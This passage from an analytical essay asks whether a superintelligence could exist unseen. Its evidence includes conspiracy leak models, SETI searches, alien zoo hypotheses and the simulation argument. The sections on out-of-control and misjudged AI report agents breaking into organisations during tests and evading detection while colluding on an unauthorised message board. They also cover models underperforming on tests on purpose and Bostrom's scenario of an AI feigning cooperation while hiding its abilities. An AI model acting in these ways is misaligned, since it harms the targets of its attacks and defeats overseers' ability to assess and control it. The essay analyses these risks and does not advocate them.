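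### How long could people keep quiet?

A large project also has to trust its staff. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a simple model of how long groups can keep secrets. It assumes that any leak by a participant exposes the secret, and that leaks happen at random at a constant rate. If N people know the secret and each has a probability p of leaking it in a given year, the chance of exposure within t years is

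L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ))

The chance that nobody leaks in a year is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that somebody does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The model uses this second figure as the yearly rate of exposure.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. They were the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, and misleading forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out. For PRISM, he used the agency's full staff of 30,000 and six years to exposure, which gives a p of about 4 in a million. The Tuskegee figure was nearly the same, but the FBI figure was about 60 times higher.

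The middle column of the table comes from Grimes's results, which use the lowest of the three leak rates. The last column uses the same formula with the FBI rate.

| Years of secrecy | Largest group with at most a 5% chance of exposure, at the lowest rate | The same, at the FBI rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 2,500 | about 42 |
| 10 | 1,257 | about 21 |
| 20 | 628 | about 10 |
| 50 | 251 | about 4 |

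The paper contained a mathematical mistake. Robbins (2017), a science writer, pointed out in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that some of the paper's curves showed the chance that a secret had *ever* come out falling as the conspirators died, which is impossible. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) fixed the equations for groups that change in size. The mistake doesn't affect the table, which assumes a constant number of people. In PLOS One's *Reader Comments* (2016), the editor who had handled the paper argued that its conclusions should survive a new analysis, and Robbins replied that this missed the main problem.

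The data are a bigger weakness. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only secrets that came out. Nobody can include the ones that never did, so the true rate of leaks might be lower. The three cases also differ greatly. Doctors published results from the Tuskegee study in medical journals, while Edward Snowden took enormous personal risks to expose PRISM.

Hagen also objects to counting whole institutions as conspirators. To test the idea that NASA faked the Moon landings, Grimes assumed that all 411,000 people who worked for it in 1965 would have known, but Hagen thinks a few hundred might have been enough. Counting too many people makes a hoax look harder to hide, but it also lowers Grimes's estimate of p, which makes secrets look easier to keep. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, each of them was about a hundred times more likely to leak than his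 figure suggests. Grimes chose large numbers to be generous to the conspirators and thinks this outweighs any bias from using only exposed secrets, but nobody has the data to check.

If all 3,000 employees of an imaginary AI company knew that it had built a superintelligence, the chance of the secret coming out within five years would be about 6% at Grimes's lowest leak rate and about 93% at the FBI rate. "Someone would have talked" is therefore a reasonable argument against a secret project of this size, but the model can't establish whether it is a strong one.

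A secret project is easier to hide when most of its workers know only their own part of it. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. The American public learned of it only in August 1945, although Soviet spies had known about it for years. An AI company could divide up its work in the same way, but it would be hard to hide what the system was from the people who trained and tested it, and a rival government might find out long before the public did.

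A leak also has to convince people. Hagen mentions several supposed confessions about the assassination of President Kennedy that never became accepted history, partly because it is hard to know how much weight to give them. An engineer who announced that their employer had a superintelligence might meet the same response. They could be more convincing if they brought evidence that outsiders could check, such as solutions to problems that no known person or machine had solved.

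### A system outside its developer's control

An AI might also be running without its developer's permission, perhaps because it had copied itself to other computers. A large model can't run on a few old laptops, so it would have to rent or steal powerful machines, or persuade someone to provide them. The owners of those machines might notice the bills or the missing capacity.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to CBS News, the agents' behaviour appeared designed to evade detection. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised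 message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI gives its own account in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 9 |
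| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | 46 |

The victim announced the attack four days before the developer traced it to its own agents. People can therefore detect an AI's actions without knowing that an AI was responsible.

Another disclosure involved a longer delay. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that, on 30 July, Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. The announcement came at least three months after the earliest of these tests, but Anthropic may have known about the break-ins for some of that time.

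In these cases, AI agents did things their developers had not authorised, and the developers sometimes took days to work out what had happened. These cases are weak evidence that a superintelligence could stay hidden for years. Suppose the chance of discovery is 10% per day for one kind of agent and 0.1% per day for another. The table shows how likely each is to remain undiscovered.

| Time | 10% chance of discovery per day | 0.1% chance of discovery per day |
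|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 39% | 99% |
| 100 days | 0.003% | 90% |
| 1 year | practically zero | 69% |
| 10 years | practically zero | 2.6% |

Nine days without discovery is only about 1.4 bits of evidence that an agent is of the stealthier kind. Even an agent of that kind would probably be discovered within ten years. To have an even chance of staying hidden that long, it would need a daily risk of discovery of about 1 in 5,300.

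The daily risk of detection may not stay constant, though. An agent might become better at hiding, or might be most likely to be caught in its first few days. The known incidents are also a biased sample, like Grimes's exposed conspiracies, because they exclude any agent that nobody noticed. And the agents in these cases attacked organisations that had reason to watch for intruders. An agent that did less would have been harder to find, but would also have had less influence.

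A superintelligence would presumably hide much better than these agents did, but that follows from the definition of a superintelligence. The incidents provide no independent evidence of how much better it would hide.

### A system whose makers misjudge it

The hardest case to rule out is one in which a company has trained a superintelligence and runs it in a well-known data centre, but believes it is an ordinary AI model. Satellite images and chip records wouldn't help, because they would show only what everyone expects to see. Employees couldn't leak the secret, because they wouldn't know it.

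A company might make this mistake without any deception by the AI, because a model's test score depends partly on the software that connects it to the task. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation tested the model on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of the task. Anyone who had seen only the lower score would have underestimated what the model could do.

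Tests also can't measure capability above a certain level. METR rates AI models by how long a skilled human would need for the tasks they can complete half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This measure can't distinguish a model slightly above that limit from one far above it.

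A failed test is still evidence against superintelligence if the model was trying to pass. The makers of a superintelligence should see it succeed almost everywhere, including at work that no benchmark covers. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's AI systems are nowhere near matching the general capabilities of humans. Others quoted in the article think AI is getting close, but none claims that superintelligence has arrived.

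Test results are weaker evidence of a model's abilities if the model might be deliberately underperforming. Researchers have found that AI models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use. A model that wanted to conceal its abilities would need to know when to do so, and recognising tests could give it that knowledge, though recognising a test doesn't mean a model will underperform on it. A model that concealed its abilities perfectly would score the same as an ordinary model, so an ordinary score would provide no evidence against such concealment.

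In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a scenario in which an AI that has become much more intelligent prepares in secret. It hides its progress from its programmers, pretends to be cooperative, and uses persuasion or hacking to gain access to resources. It acts openly only once it is strong enough that secrecy no longer matters. A misaligned AI would have a reason to behave well while it was weak, because its developers could switch it off if it did not. Good behaviour at that stage is therefore poor evidence that an AI shares its developers' goals.

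Bostrom's scenario explains why an AI might hide its abilities but doesn't show that it would succeed. If capabilities grow gradually, AI systems should start trying to hide their abilities before they can do it well. Developers would catch some of these attempts, which would warn them about later systems. They might get no such warning if an AI's abilities increased very suddenly, and they could miss it if they dismissed the early attempts as harmless faults. The likelihood that a superintelligence has been misjudged therefore depends heavily on how fast AI can improve without anyone noticing.

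Yampolskiy describes a much longer covert phase in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*. He argues that a hostile AI might be functionally immortal, so a few decades would matter little to it. It could gain people's trust and become part of their power grids, financial systems and hospitals. By the time it acted openly, people would depend on it too much to resist. If he is right, the absence of an attack so far is only weak evidence that no patient, hostile AI exists.

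Waiting would be risky even for an AI that doesn't age. Companies regularly replace their AI models, so a company might shut down a waiting model before it could carry out its plan. A rival developer might build another superintelligence with different goals. People would also have more time to discover the concealment, perhaps with better tools for examining what happens inside a model. The AI would have to guard against these risks without arousing suspicion.

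Yampolskiy describes a danger from future AI and doesn't claim that a hidden superintelligence exists now. His scenario also makes it hard to know what would count as evidence for one. In it, people hand more and more decisions to AI because it is useful and convenient. We would expect that even without a hidden superintelligence encouraging it, so growing dependence on AI is little evidence that one exists.

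## Could a superintelligence from beyond Earth be nearby and unseen?

In 1950, over lunch at Los Alamos, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was, meaning aliens. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026) gives the average age of the galaxy's rocky planets as about 7 billion years. If technology usually takes as long to appear as it did on Earth, the typical technological species has a head start of about 2.5 billion years on us. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) reports that most estimates of the time needed to settle the galaxy are around ten million years.

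A species with that much of a head start might well have become a superintelligence or built one. Crawford calls the possible targets of a search technological "entities" instead of "life", because machines could be more common than the living things that first made them. Most answers to the Fermi paradox are that nobody is out there, that nobody travels, or that technological species soon destroy themselves. A few are that something is already here or close by, and we can't see it.

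### Ways to be here and hidden

John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis in 1973. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) describes it as the idea that one or more civilisations know about us and could reach us, but have decided not to disturb us or reveal themselves. They may be waiting for us to pass some technological, intellectual or social milestone. *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?* (2012) lists several of Ball's variants. In the strictest, Earth is off limits. In others, a few discreet scientists are allowed in, aliens occasionally meddle, or the whole planet is a laboratory experiment.

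In 2001 the science-fiction writer Stephen Baxter proposed the planetarium hypothesis, the idea that someone has put us inside something like a virtual-reality planetarium that shows a universe without aliens. He estimated the energy this would take and concluded that a civilisation commanding the power of a whole galaxy could keep up a perfect illusion for humanity today, but that none could do so for a human culture spread across about 100 light years. People could therefore test the hypothesis by travelling far enough, but they won't be able to travel that far soon.

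The physicist Beatriz Gato-Rivera conjectures in *Brane Worlds, the Subanthropic Principle and the Undetectability Conjecture* that advanced civilisations generally camouflage their planets for security, because some other advanced civilisations are aggressive. An outside observer would get only distorted readings of, say, a planet's temperature or air. Gato-Rivera adds in *A Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2005) that a civilisation might leak radio signals for only a few hundred years before learning to hide. Another planet's last broadcasts could have passed Earth 200,000 years ago.

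| | Why they hide | Who has to go along with it | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoo | To protect, study or watch us | Everyone who can reach Earth | Conceal their own activity, stop trespassers and prevent accidents |
| Planetarium | To make the universe look empty | Whoever runs the illusion, and anyone who could break into it | Fake everything we observe beyond a certain distance |
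| Undetectability Conjecture | To avoid attack | Nobody has to agree, but nearly all must make the same choice | Camouflage whole planets against expert observers |

Gato-Rivera's conjecture has the advantage that it doesn't require anyone to hide for our sake, since camouflage good enough to fool a rival superintelligence would easily fool us. The conjecture doesn't imply that anyone is nearby, but she separately suggests that the solar system belongs to a peaceful civilisation that treats us as a protected species, much as we treat mountain gorillas. She thinks the lack of any recorded attack by aggressive aliens could be a clue to this. But the lack of an attack is at least as probable if there are no aliens nearby, so it doesn't favour her suggestion over that possibility.

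In *Too Damned Quiet?*, Kent (2011) describes how the galaxy could become quiet without every species choosing to hide. If conspicuous species tend to attract predators and die out, the survivors will mostly be inconspicuous, including some that merely lacked the initiative to advertise. Kent acknowledges that attacking a conspicuous planet may expose the attacker to other predators. If that risk deters everyone, noisy species survive and keep broadcasting. Kent replies that a mixture of bold and cautious species could still suppress most conspicuous behaviour. But if the galaxy's species are cautious and stay at home, we have less reason to think that one of them has come here.

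### It takes only one dissenter

The standard objection to the zoo hypothesis is that a single civilisation could end the zoo by contacting us, as *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) points out. Suppose each civilisation that can reach Earth decides independently and has a 99% chance of keeping the rule against contact. With 10 civilisations, the chance that all of them keep it is about 90%. With 100 it is about 37%, and with 1,000 it is about 1 in 23,000. The hypothesis is meant to explain why we haven't detected other civilisations even if they are common, but it becomes less plausible the more of them there are.

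A milder form of the same objection applies to Gato-Rivera's version. If one civilisation neglected its camouflage, it would expose only itself, but we would still have seen an alien civilisation.

Defenders of the zoo hypothesis can deny that the groups decide independently. According to *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis*, Hair argued in 2011 that the galaxy's first successful civilisation could influence all later ones and establish a single dominant culture. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* responds that civilisations would have to pass this culture on without a break, and that the first civilisation, or another early one, would have to last an extremely long time.

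*The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016) explores these conditions with a simple model. If civilisations typically last less than a million years, the galaxy probably splits into many separate groups, and one very old civilisation isn't enough to unite them. A single club can form if all civilisations last much longer than a million years, but only if they also appear fairly close together in time. The study doesn't rule out the zoo hypothesis, but it shows that the hypothesis depends on demanding conditions.

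The objection is much weaker against a lone superintelligence. A machine that took control of the galaxy early and never changed its goals would not need the agreement of equals or successors. But each detail this scenario requires lowers its prior probability: one agent must have gained control of everything within reach of Earth, kept it for as long as life has existed here, and had a policy of leaving us alone throughout.

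### What searches could have found

The case for deliberate hiding also assumes that we would otherwise have noticed something by now, which is far from clear for radio signals. In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) treat the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) as the exploration of an enormous volume, whose dimensions include a transmitter's position, strength and frequency, and when its signal arrives. They calculate that several large radio searches have together covered about the same fraction of this volume as the fraction of the Earth's oceans that would fit in a large hot tub or small swimming pool.

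*The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) reports that the astronomer Jill Tarter and her colleagues had earlier estimated the fraction at between 5 × 10⁻²⁶ and 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. In the ocean comparison, that is between about a drop of water and about 2,100 litres. The range is so wide because Tarter's team considered transmitter lifetimes from 100 years to 3 billion years.

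One search that Wright and colleagues discuss covered 692 stars. It would have detected a steady, narrow signal near any of them if the signal was in the right frequency range and at least as strong as one from a 5-trillion-watt transmitter broadcasting in all directions. It found none. But the search could not rule out a network of one-megawatt beacons less than a light year apart, which is closer than the Sun is to any other star.

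These tiny fractions are not detection probabilities. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) objects that the calculation doesn't show where signals are likely, so much of the unsearched volume might have almost no chance of containing one. If aliens wanted our attention and chose an obvious frequency, a small search could be quite informative, but a radio search can't find an agent that doesn't transmit.

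An agent that sends no signals still has to get rid of heat. A civilisation that captured most of a galaxy's starlight would have to release that energy again, mainly as infrared radiation. A survey of about 100,000 galaxies, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2015), found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. Sandberg and colleagues note that only a small subset were consistent with more than 50%.

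Wright and colleagues consider this a weak limit, but a necessary start. They recall a reviewer who mocked an early experiment on neutrinos from the Sun by comparing it to standing on a mountain, reaching for the Moon, and concluding that the Moon was more than eight feet away. They think he was wrong to dismiss the experiment, because science often begins by ruling out the most obvious possibilities. The galaxy survey excludes some extremely overt agents, but an agent that used all the light of a thousand stars in a galaxy of 100 billion would take only one part in 100 million of the galaxy's starlight and escape notice.

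Project Hephaistos searches individual stars in our galaxy for waste heat from Dyson spheres, which are structures or swarms of structures that collect a large share of a star's light. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) combined data from the Gaia, 2MASS and WISE surveys. From a sample of 5 million stars, they selected seven candidates, all small, cool stars that gave off more infrared than expected.

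Later work has weakened the case for most of the candidates. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) found radio sources very close in the sky to three of the seven. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) examined nine candidates in older data and found significant contamination in two, suggestive evidence of it in one, marginal evidence in four and no obvious contamination in two. The contamination probably comes from hot, dusty galaxies that lie behind the stars.

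A one-in-a-million coincidence should happen about five times among 5 million stars. Two candidates without an obvious explanation are therefore weak evidence of Dyson spheres, though they deserve a closer look. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports James Webb Space Telescope observations of two of the project's candidates.

Waste-heat searches would also miss a superintelligence with modest power needs. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, roughly one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output. Even if a superintelligence used ten thousand times as much, its waste heat would still be far too faint for these surveys to detect beside its star.

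The gap in our searches is even larger inside the solar system. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011) argue in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* that we would probably not have noticed an uncrewed alien probe, because space is vast and people have searched little of it. *The Nine Axes of Merit for Technosignature Searches* (2019) calls the completeness of such searches "extremely low", although existing instruments could do many of them. Wright and colleagues offer a comparison with humans, who can fly across the Earth in days but have left no obvious sign of themselves in most places on its surface.

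We would almost certainly have noticed an agent that had taken over the Earth, but we could easily have missed a small, idle machine on an asteroid.

Crawford recommends searching the solar system because objects can outlast their makers. Suppose, very optimistically, that one technological civilisation has arisen in the galaxy every year and that each lasts 1,000 years. Only about 1,000 would exist now, or one for every 100 million stars, but about 10 billion would have existed at some time. A visitor's abandoned equipment could then be here even if its makers died out long ago.

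He also describes a possible test of the zoo hypothesis, based on a suggestion by the astronomer Alexey Arkhipov. Even civilisations that never leave their own planetary systems would produce a lot of space debris. Starlight would eventually push the smallest pieces, such as micron-sized specks of unusual alloys, into interstellar space. Zookeepers might be able to hide themselves but not keep this dust out of the solar system, where we could look for it in lunar soil. Finding some would show that spacefaring civilisations have existed, but not that any are hiding from us.

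### Does the silence need explaining?

Sandberg and colleagues argue that an apparently empty galaxy isn't surprising. If they are right, the zoo hypothesis and similar ideas lose most of their support. People usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, and how long a civilisation remains detectable. Most people enter a single best guess for each factor, which implies certainty about numbers that nobody knows.

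To show why this matters, Sandberg and colleagues imagine nine factors that multiply to give the chance of a civilisation arising at a star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives one chance in a billion per star, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have about 100 civilisations on average. The probability of its having none is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when they draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

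The average is still 100 civilisations per galaxy, but a minority of crowded galaxies account for most of it. A few low factors are enough to leave a galaxy empty. If three of the nine factors are 0.01 instead of 0.1, the expected number of civilisations falls from 100 to 0.1.

In their more realistic model, the greatest uncertainty is about how often life begins, which they allow to vary by many dozens of powers of ten. The mean number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy is 27 million, but the median is only 0.32. They find a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before taking into account that we have seen nobody. When they instead combine different published estimates, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy is 30%.

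The equation counts only detectable civilisations, so it leaves out any that hide. But the model assumes that at least 1% are detectable, so including the rest would raise the total at most a hundredfold. That makes little difference, because the total could easily be ten billion times too small for us to have even one neighbour.

Someone with good evidence that life begins easily could reject the very wide range, and much of the paradox would return. Crawford cites life's early appearance on Earth as one reason to expect life to be common. Sandberg and colleagues reply that this is weaker evidence than it looks, because observers may arise only on planets where life began early enough for them to evolve.

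In 2024, Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch argued that the answer to the Fermi paradox may be "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", where "nothing" means that technological civilisations have been very rare or have never existed elsewhere. They reasoned that if such civilisations had been common, life on Earth would be unlikely to have evolved for billions of years without obvious interference, unless they were deliberately leaving us alone. In his 2026 paper, however, Crawford accepts the objection about dissenters and concludes that optimistic estimates are probably wrong. His conclusion is therefore close to that of Sandberg and colleagues, though he reaches it by a different argument.

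Sandberg and colleagues also allow for a systematic failure, in which a single cause, such as a successful zoo, would make every search miss every civilisation. The strongest evidence they consider is that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy, which raises the probability that we are alone from 52% to 99.6%. The next table, calculated from their results, shows roughly how that probability changes if we add a chance that any other civilisations would all be hidden.

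| Chance that all the others would be hidden, if they exist | Probability that we are alone | Probability that others exist and are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 0 |
| 1% | 98.7% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 91% | 8% |
| 50% | 68% | 32% |

No value in the last column exceeds 48%, the model's initial probability that other civilisations exist. Most of the probability in that column also covers agents anywhere in the galaxy, so the probability that one is near us is lower still. The values in the first column should be small if there are many civilisations, because one dissenter is enough to end the concealment.

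The settlement evidence is also the hardest to model. Checking 1,000 stars for signals would raise the probability that we are alone only from 52% to 53%, and the galaxy survey would raise it to about 66% under the paper's assumptions. On this weaker evidence, it remains quite likely that other civilisations exist but are far away, which would explain why we haven't detected them without assuming that they are hiding.

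Sandberg and colleagues point out that people consider proposals like the zoo hypothesis because they could explain the silence, without any independent evidence for them. If the galaxy was likely to look empty anyway, the zoo hypothesis loses its main support. It could still be true, but its probability then depends on how plausible its own assumptions are.

### A list that is never complete

In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) uses game theory to study whether an agent that has located another should attack it, collaborate with it or do neither. Dam examined sixteen treatments of this choice and found that ten assume a complete list of players. Dam instead assumes an "open roster", in which no agent can be certain it has found all the others. Under what Dam calls a "plausible" prior, an agent assigns a positive probability to the existence of undiscovered agents, whatever it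 has found so far.

A plausible prior never excludes undiscovered agents, but only because Dam defines "plausible" that way. The definition applies Cromwell's rule to neighbours, so the probability that they exist must be above zero but could be one in a quintillion. Dam allows that it "can be extremely unlikely" for an agent to have missed someone nearby. The model also assumes that any capable agent takes up space and is never absolutely cold, so others could in principle detect even the agents that remain unseen.

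Dam proves a result about choices. In one example, an agent faces a known attacker, and time passes in steps. If nobody else interferes, attacking first gives the agent an expected 2.63 steps of survival, compared with 1.91 for doing nothing. Attacking remains the better choice, whatever else the agent believes, as long as it thinks the chance of an unobserved agent interfering is at most 44.5%. If the agent plans for two hundred later steps instead of two, the limit drops to 3.9%. Someone who thinks the chance of interference is one in a million is far below either limit and can keep the original choice, though it may still turn out to be wrong.

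## Can argument alone make a hidden superintelligence likely?

Some people think our universe is quite probably a simulation with a maker. Their confidence comes entirely from argument. Nobody has seen such a maker, and no telescope could find one, because everything we could observe would be part of the simulation.

The best-known argument is the one that Bostrom published in 2003. It starts with computing power. He estimates that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating every human brain in history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. (The factors in his footnote actually multiply to more than ten times that, but the argument has plenty of room to spare.) One such computer could therefore run the whole mental history of humanity in a tiny fraction of a second, and an advanced civilisation could build a great many of them. Bostrom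 calls civilisations with this level of technology "posthuman", and calls their simulations of people like us "ancestor-simulations". He concludes that at least one of these claims is true:

- Almost no civilisations at our level ever become posthuman.
- Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
- Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

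The reasoning behind this is a simple fraction. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in running simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people who live in simulations is then

f_sim = f_P × f_I × N / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

The product f_P × f_I × N is the number of simulated histories for each real one, and the 1 stands for the real history. The table uses made-up figures.

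| Become posthuman | Interested | Simulations each | Simulated histories per real one | People in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1,000,000 | 100 | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

In the first row, 99% of civilisations die out or stagnate, and 99% of the rest have no interest in simulating anyone, yet nearly everybody is simulated. That remains true unless the first two fractions are extremely small or each interested civilisation runs far fewer simulations than it could. The formula also assumes that a simulated history contains as many people as a real one. If each simulation in the first row contained a thousandth as many, the share of people in simulations would drop to 9%.

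Bostrom claims only that one of the three alternatives is true, although news reports often present his argument as showing that we live in a simulation. In 2003 he suggested dividing our confidence "roughly evenly" between them, which gives a simulation about one chance in three. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he gives it a "substantial probability" and declines to name a number. He also reports that people often tell him one alternative is obviously true, but that they disagree about which.

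### From simulated people to us

Simulated people matter to the count only if they are conscious. You know that you have experiences, so you can't be a simulated person who has none. Bostrom assumes that a computer would have experiences if it copied the workings of a human brain in fine enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses. He admits that this assumption is somewhat controversial.

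The philosopher John Searle, who denied that simulating a mind is enough to produce one, pointed out in 1980 that a simulated rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts that simulating a thing doesn't automatically produce it, and that a film of a brain is not conscious. But it argues that a physical machine could be conscious if its parts affected one another in the right way. The unresolved question is whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition, which a simulated calculator really does perform. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that simulated people would be conscious can be at most 60% confident of being one.

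To get from the share of people in simulations to the probability that *we* are in one, Bostrom also uses what he calls a bland indifference principle. If a fraction x of all people with human experiences are simulated, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, you should assign a probability of x to being simulated. He compares this to a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 30% of people carry it and you have never been tested, the probability that you carry it is 30%. This is safer than the reasoning that gave a hidden agent a 50% chance of existing, because it relies on a known share of actual people, which stays the same however you divide up the possibilities.

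A common objection is that we may have been born before anyone runs the simulations. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira, 2017) quotes a story by John Leslie that helps to answer it. Experimenters give emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand people in a later one. You have an emerald but don't know which century you are in. If everyone with an emerald bets on the earlier century, three people win and five thousand lose. Bostrom answers the objection in much the same way. The story supports the principle, but it doesn't make the simulations any more likely, because in the story you know that the experimenters will hand out the later emeralds, and we don't know that anyone will run the simulations.

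The condition that you have no relevant information is also quite hard to meet. The philosopher Brian Weatherson argued in 2003 that Bostrom's principle can be read in four ways, none of which supports Bostrom's conclusion. Bostrom suggests that simulators might be more interested in famous people and might simulate everyone else only roughly. If so, someone like Elon Musk has an extra reason to suspect he is simulated, and the rest of us have a small reason to think we are not.

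Another objection is that the argument undermines itself. Its estimates of computing power rely on physics we learned by observing a world that might be a simulation, and computers outside that simulation might be nothing like ours. Bostrom replies that if we are not in a simulation, our physics is genuine and the argument works as stated. If we are in one, then simulations exist, and he concludes that nearly everyone like us is simulated. That does not follow, because unsimulated people could still far outnumber simulated ones, although we would be simulated either way.

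### Why Kipping gets less than one half

The astronomer Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, merges Bostrom's first two alternatives into a single hypothesis, that nobody runs such simulations. He gives this the same prior probability as the hypothesis that somebody does. If nobody runs them, we certainly live in the original world. If somebody does, there are N simulated worlds and one original, so the chance that ours is simulated is N/(N + 1). Averaging the two cases gives

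P(we are simulated) = ½ × N/(N + 1)

With one simulation this is 25%, and with 99 it is 49.5%. It gets closer to 50% as N grows but never reaches it.

This is a good answer to Musk, whom Kipping quotes as saying that the odds are a billion to one against our living in the original world. Musk's figure assumes that somebody runs the simulations. Kipping's result is less of a problem for Bostrom, whose even split between three alternatives gives a simulation only one chance in three. The two figures differ mainly because Kipping combined two of the alternatives before dividing the probability equally, so the principle of indifference again gives an answer that depends on how the alternatives are grouped. The limit of 50% also depends on the equal priors. Someone who is 90% confident that simulations exist will end up about 90% confident of being in one. Kipping acknowledges that equal priors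 may give the simulation hypothesis too much weight, since it is much more complex.

Kipping's model also allows for simulations within simulations. The physicist Sean Carroll discusses a difficulty with this in *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* (2016). Each simulated world has less computing power than the world that runs it, so at some depth worlds can no longer run realistic simulations. If each world runs many simulations, most worlds are at that lowest level. A typical simulated person should therefore expect to live where realistic simulations are impossible, although the argument began with the claim that they are possible. Kipping replies that people at the lowest level could still build impressive simulations without conscious inhabitants, and so come up with the same argument.

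The fact that we don't run any such simulations ourselves makes little difference to Kipping's figure. With ten simulations per world and many levels, for example, taking it into account gives about 47%. But if we started running simulations with conscious people in them, the hypothesis that nobody does so would be false, and Kipping and Bostrom agree that we would then almost certainly be simulated ourselves. Ordinary observation could therefore make a hidden simulator much more likely without anyone seeing the simulator.

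### What could an experiment show?

Physicists have also looked for more direct tests. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) consider what we would notice if our universe were simulated the way physicists simulate the forces inside atomic nuclei, with a grid of points in place of continuous space and time. They assume a cubic grid and a simple version of the method. Moving along the lines of such a grid differs from moving diagonally, so the most energetic cosmic rays, which are particles from space, might arrive in a pattern that reflects the grid's axes. From the energies of known cosmic rays, Beane and his colleagues calculate that the points of any such grid must be less than about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ metres apart, roughly a trillionth of the width of a proton.

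The limit applies only to simulators who use that kind of grid. Physicists already have improved methods that remove many of its side effects, and Bostrom thinks covering the whole universe with a uniform grid would be wildly wasteful. Suppose one simulator in a hundred would use a grid coarse enough to detect. Finding nothing would then multiply the odds of a simulation by 0.99, which lowers a probability of one third to about 33.1%. Finding the pattern would be far more informative, but space might have a grid structure that nobody built.

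In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), the astrophysicist Franco Vazza uses the physics of information to calculate the minimum energy a simulation would need to store a description of what it simulates.

| What is simulated | Energy needed to begin | Vazza's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The visible universe, in full detail | More than the visible universe contains | Impossible |
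| The Earth, in full detail | As much as converting all the stars of a typical globular cluster into energy | Practically impossible |
| The Earth, in just enough detail to match our experiments | What the Sun gives off in about two minutes | Affordable to begin, but impossible to run fast enough |

The last case still needs a lot of detail because of neutrinos, particles that can pass through the Earth. Detectors at the South Pole have recorded high-energy neutrinos coming up from below, so Vazza argues that a simulator could not save computation by simulating the planet's interior only roughly. He concludes that a universe with the same physics as ours could not simulate ours, though one with very different physics might.

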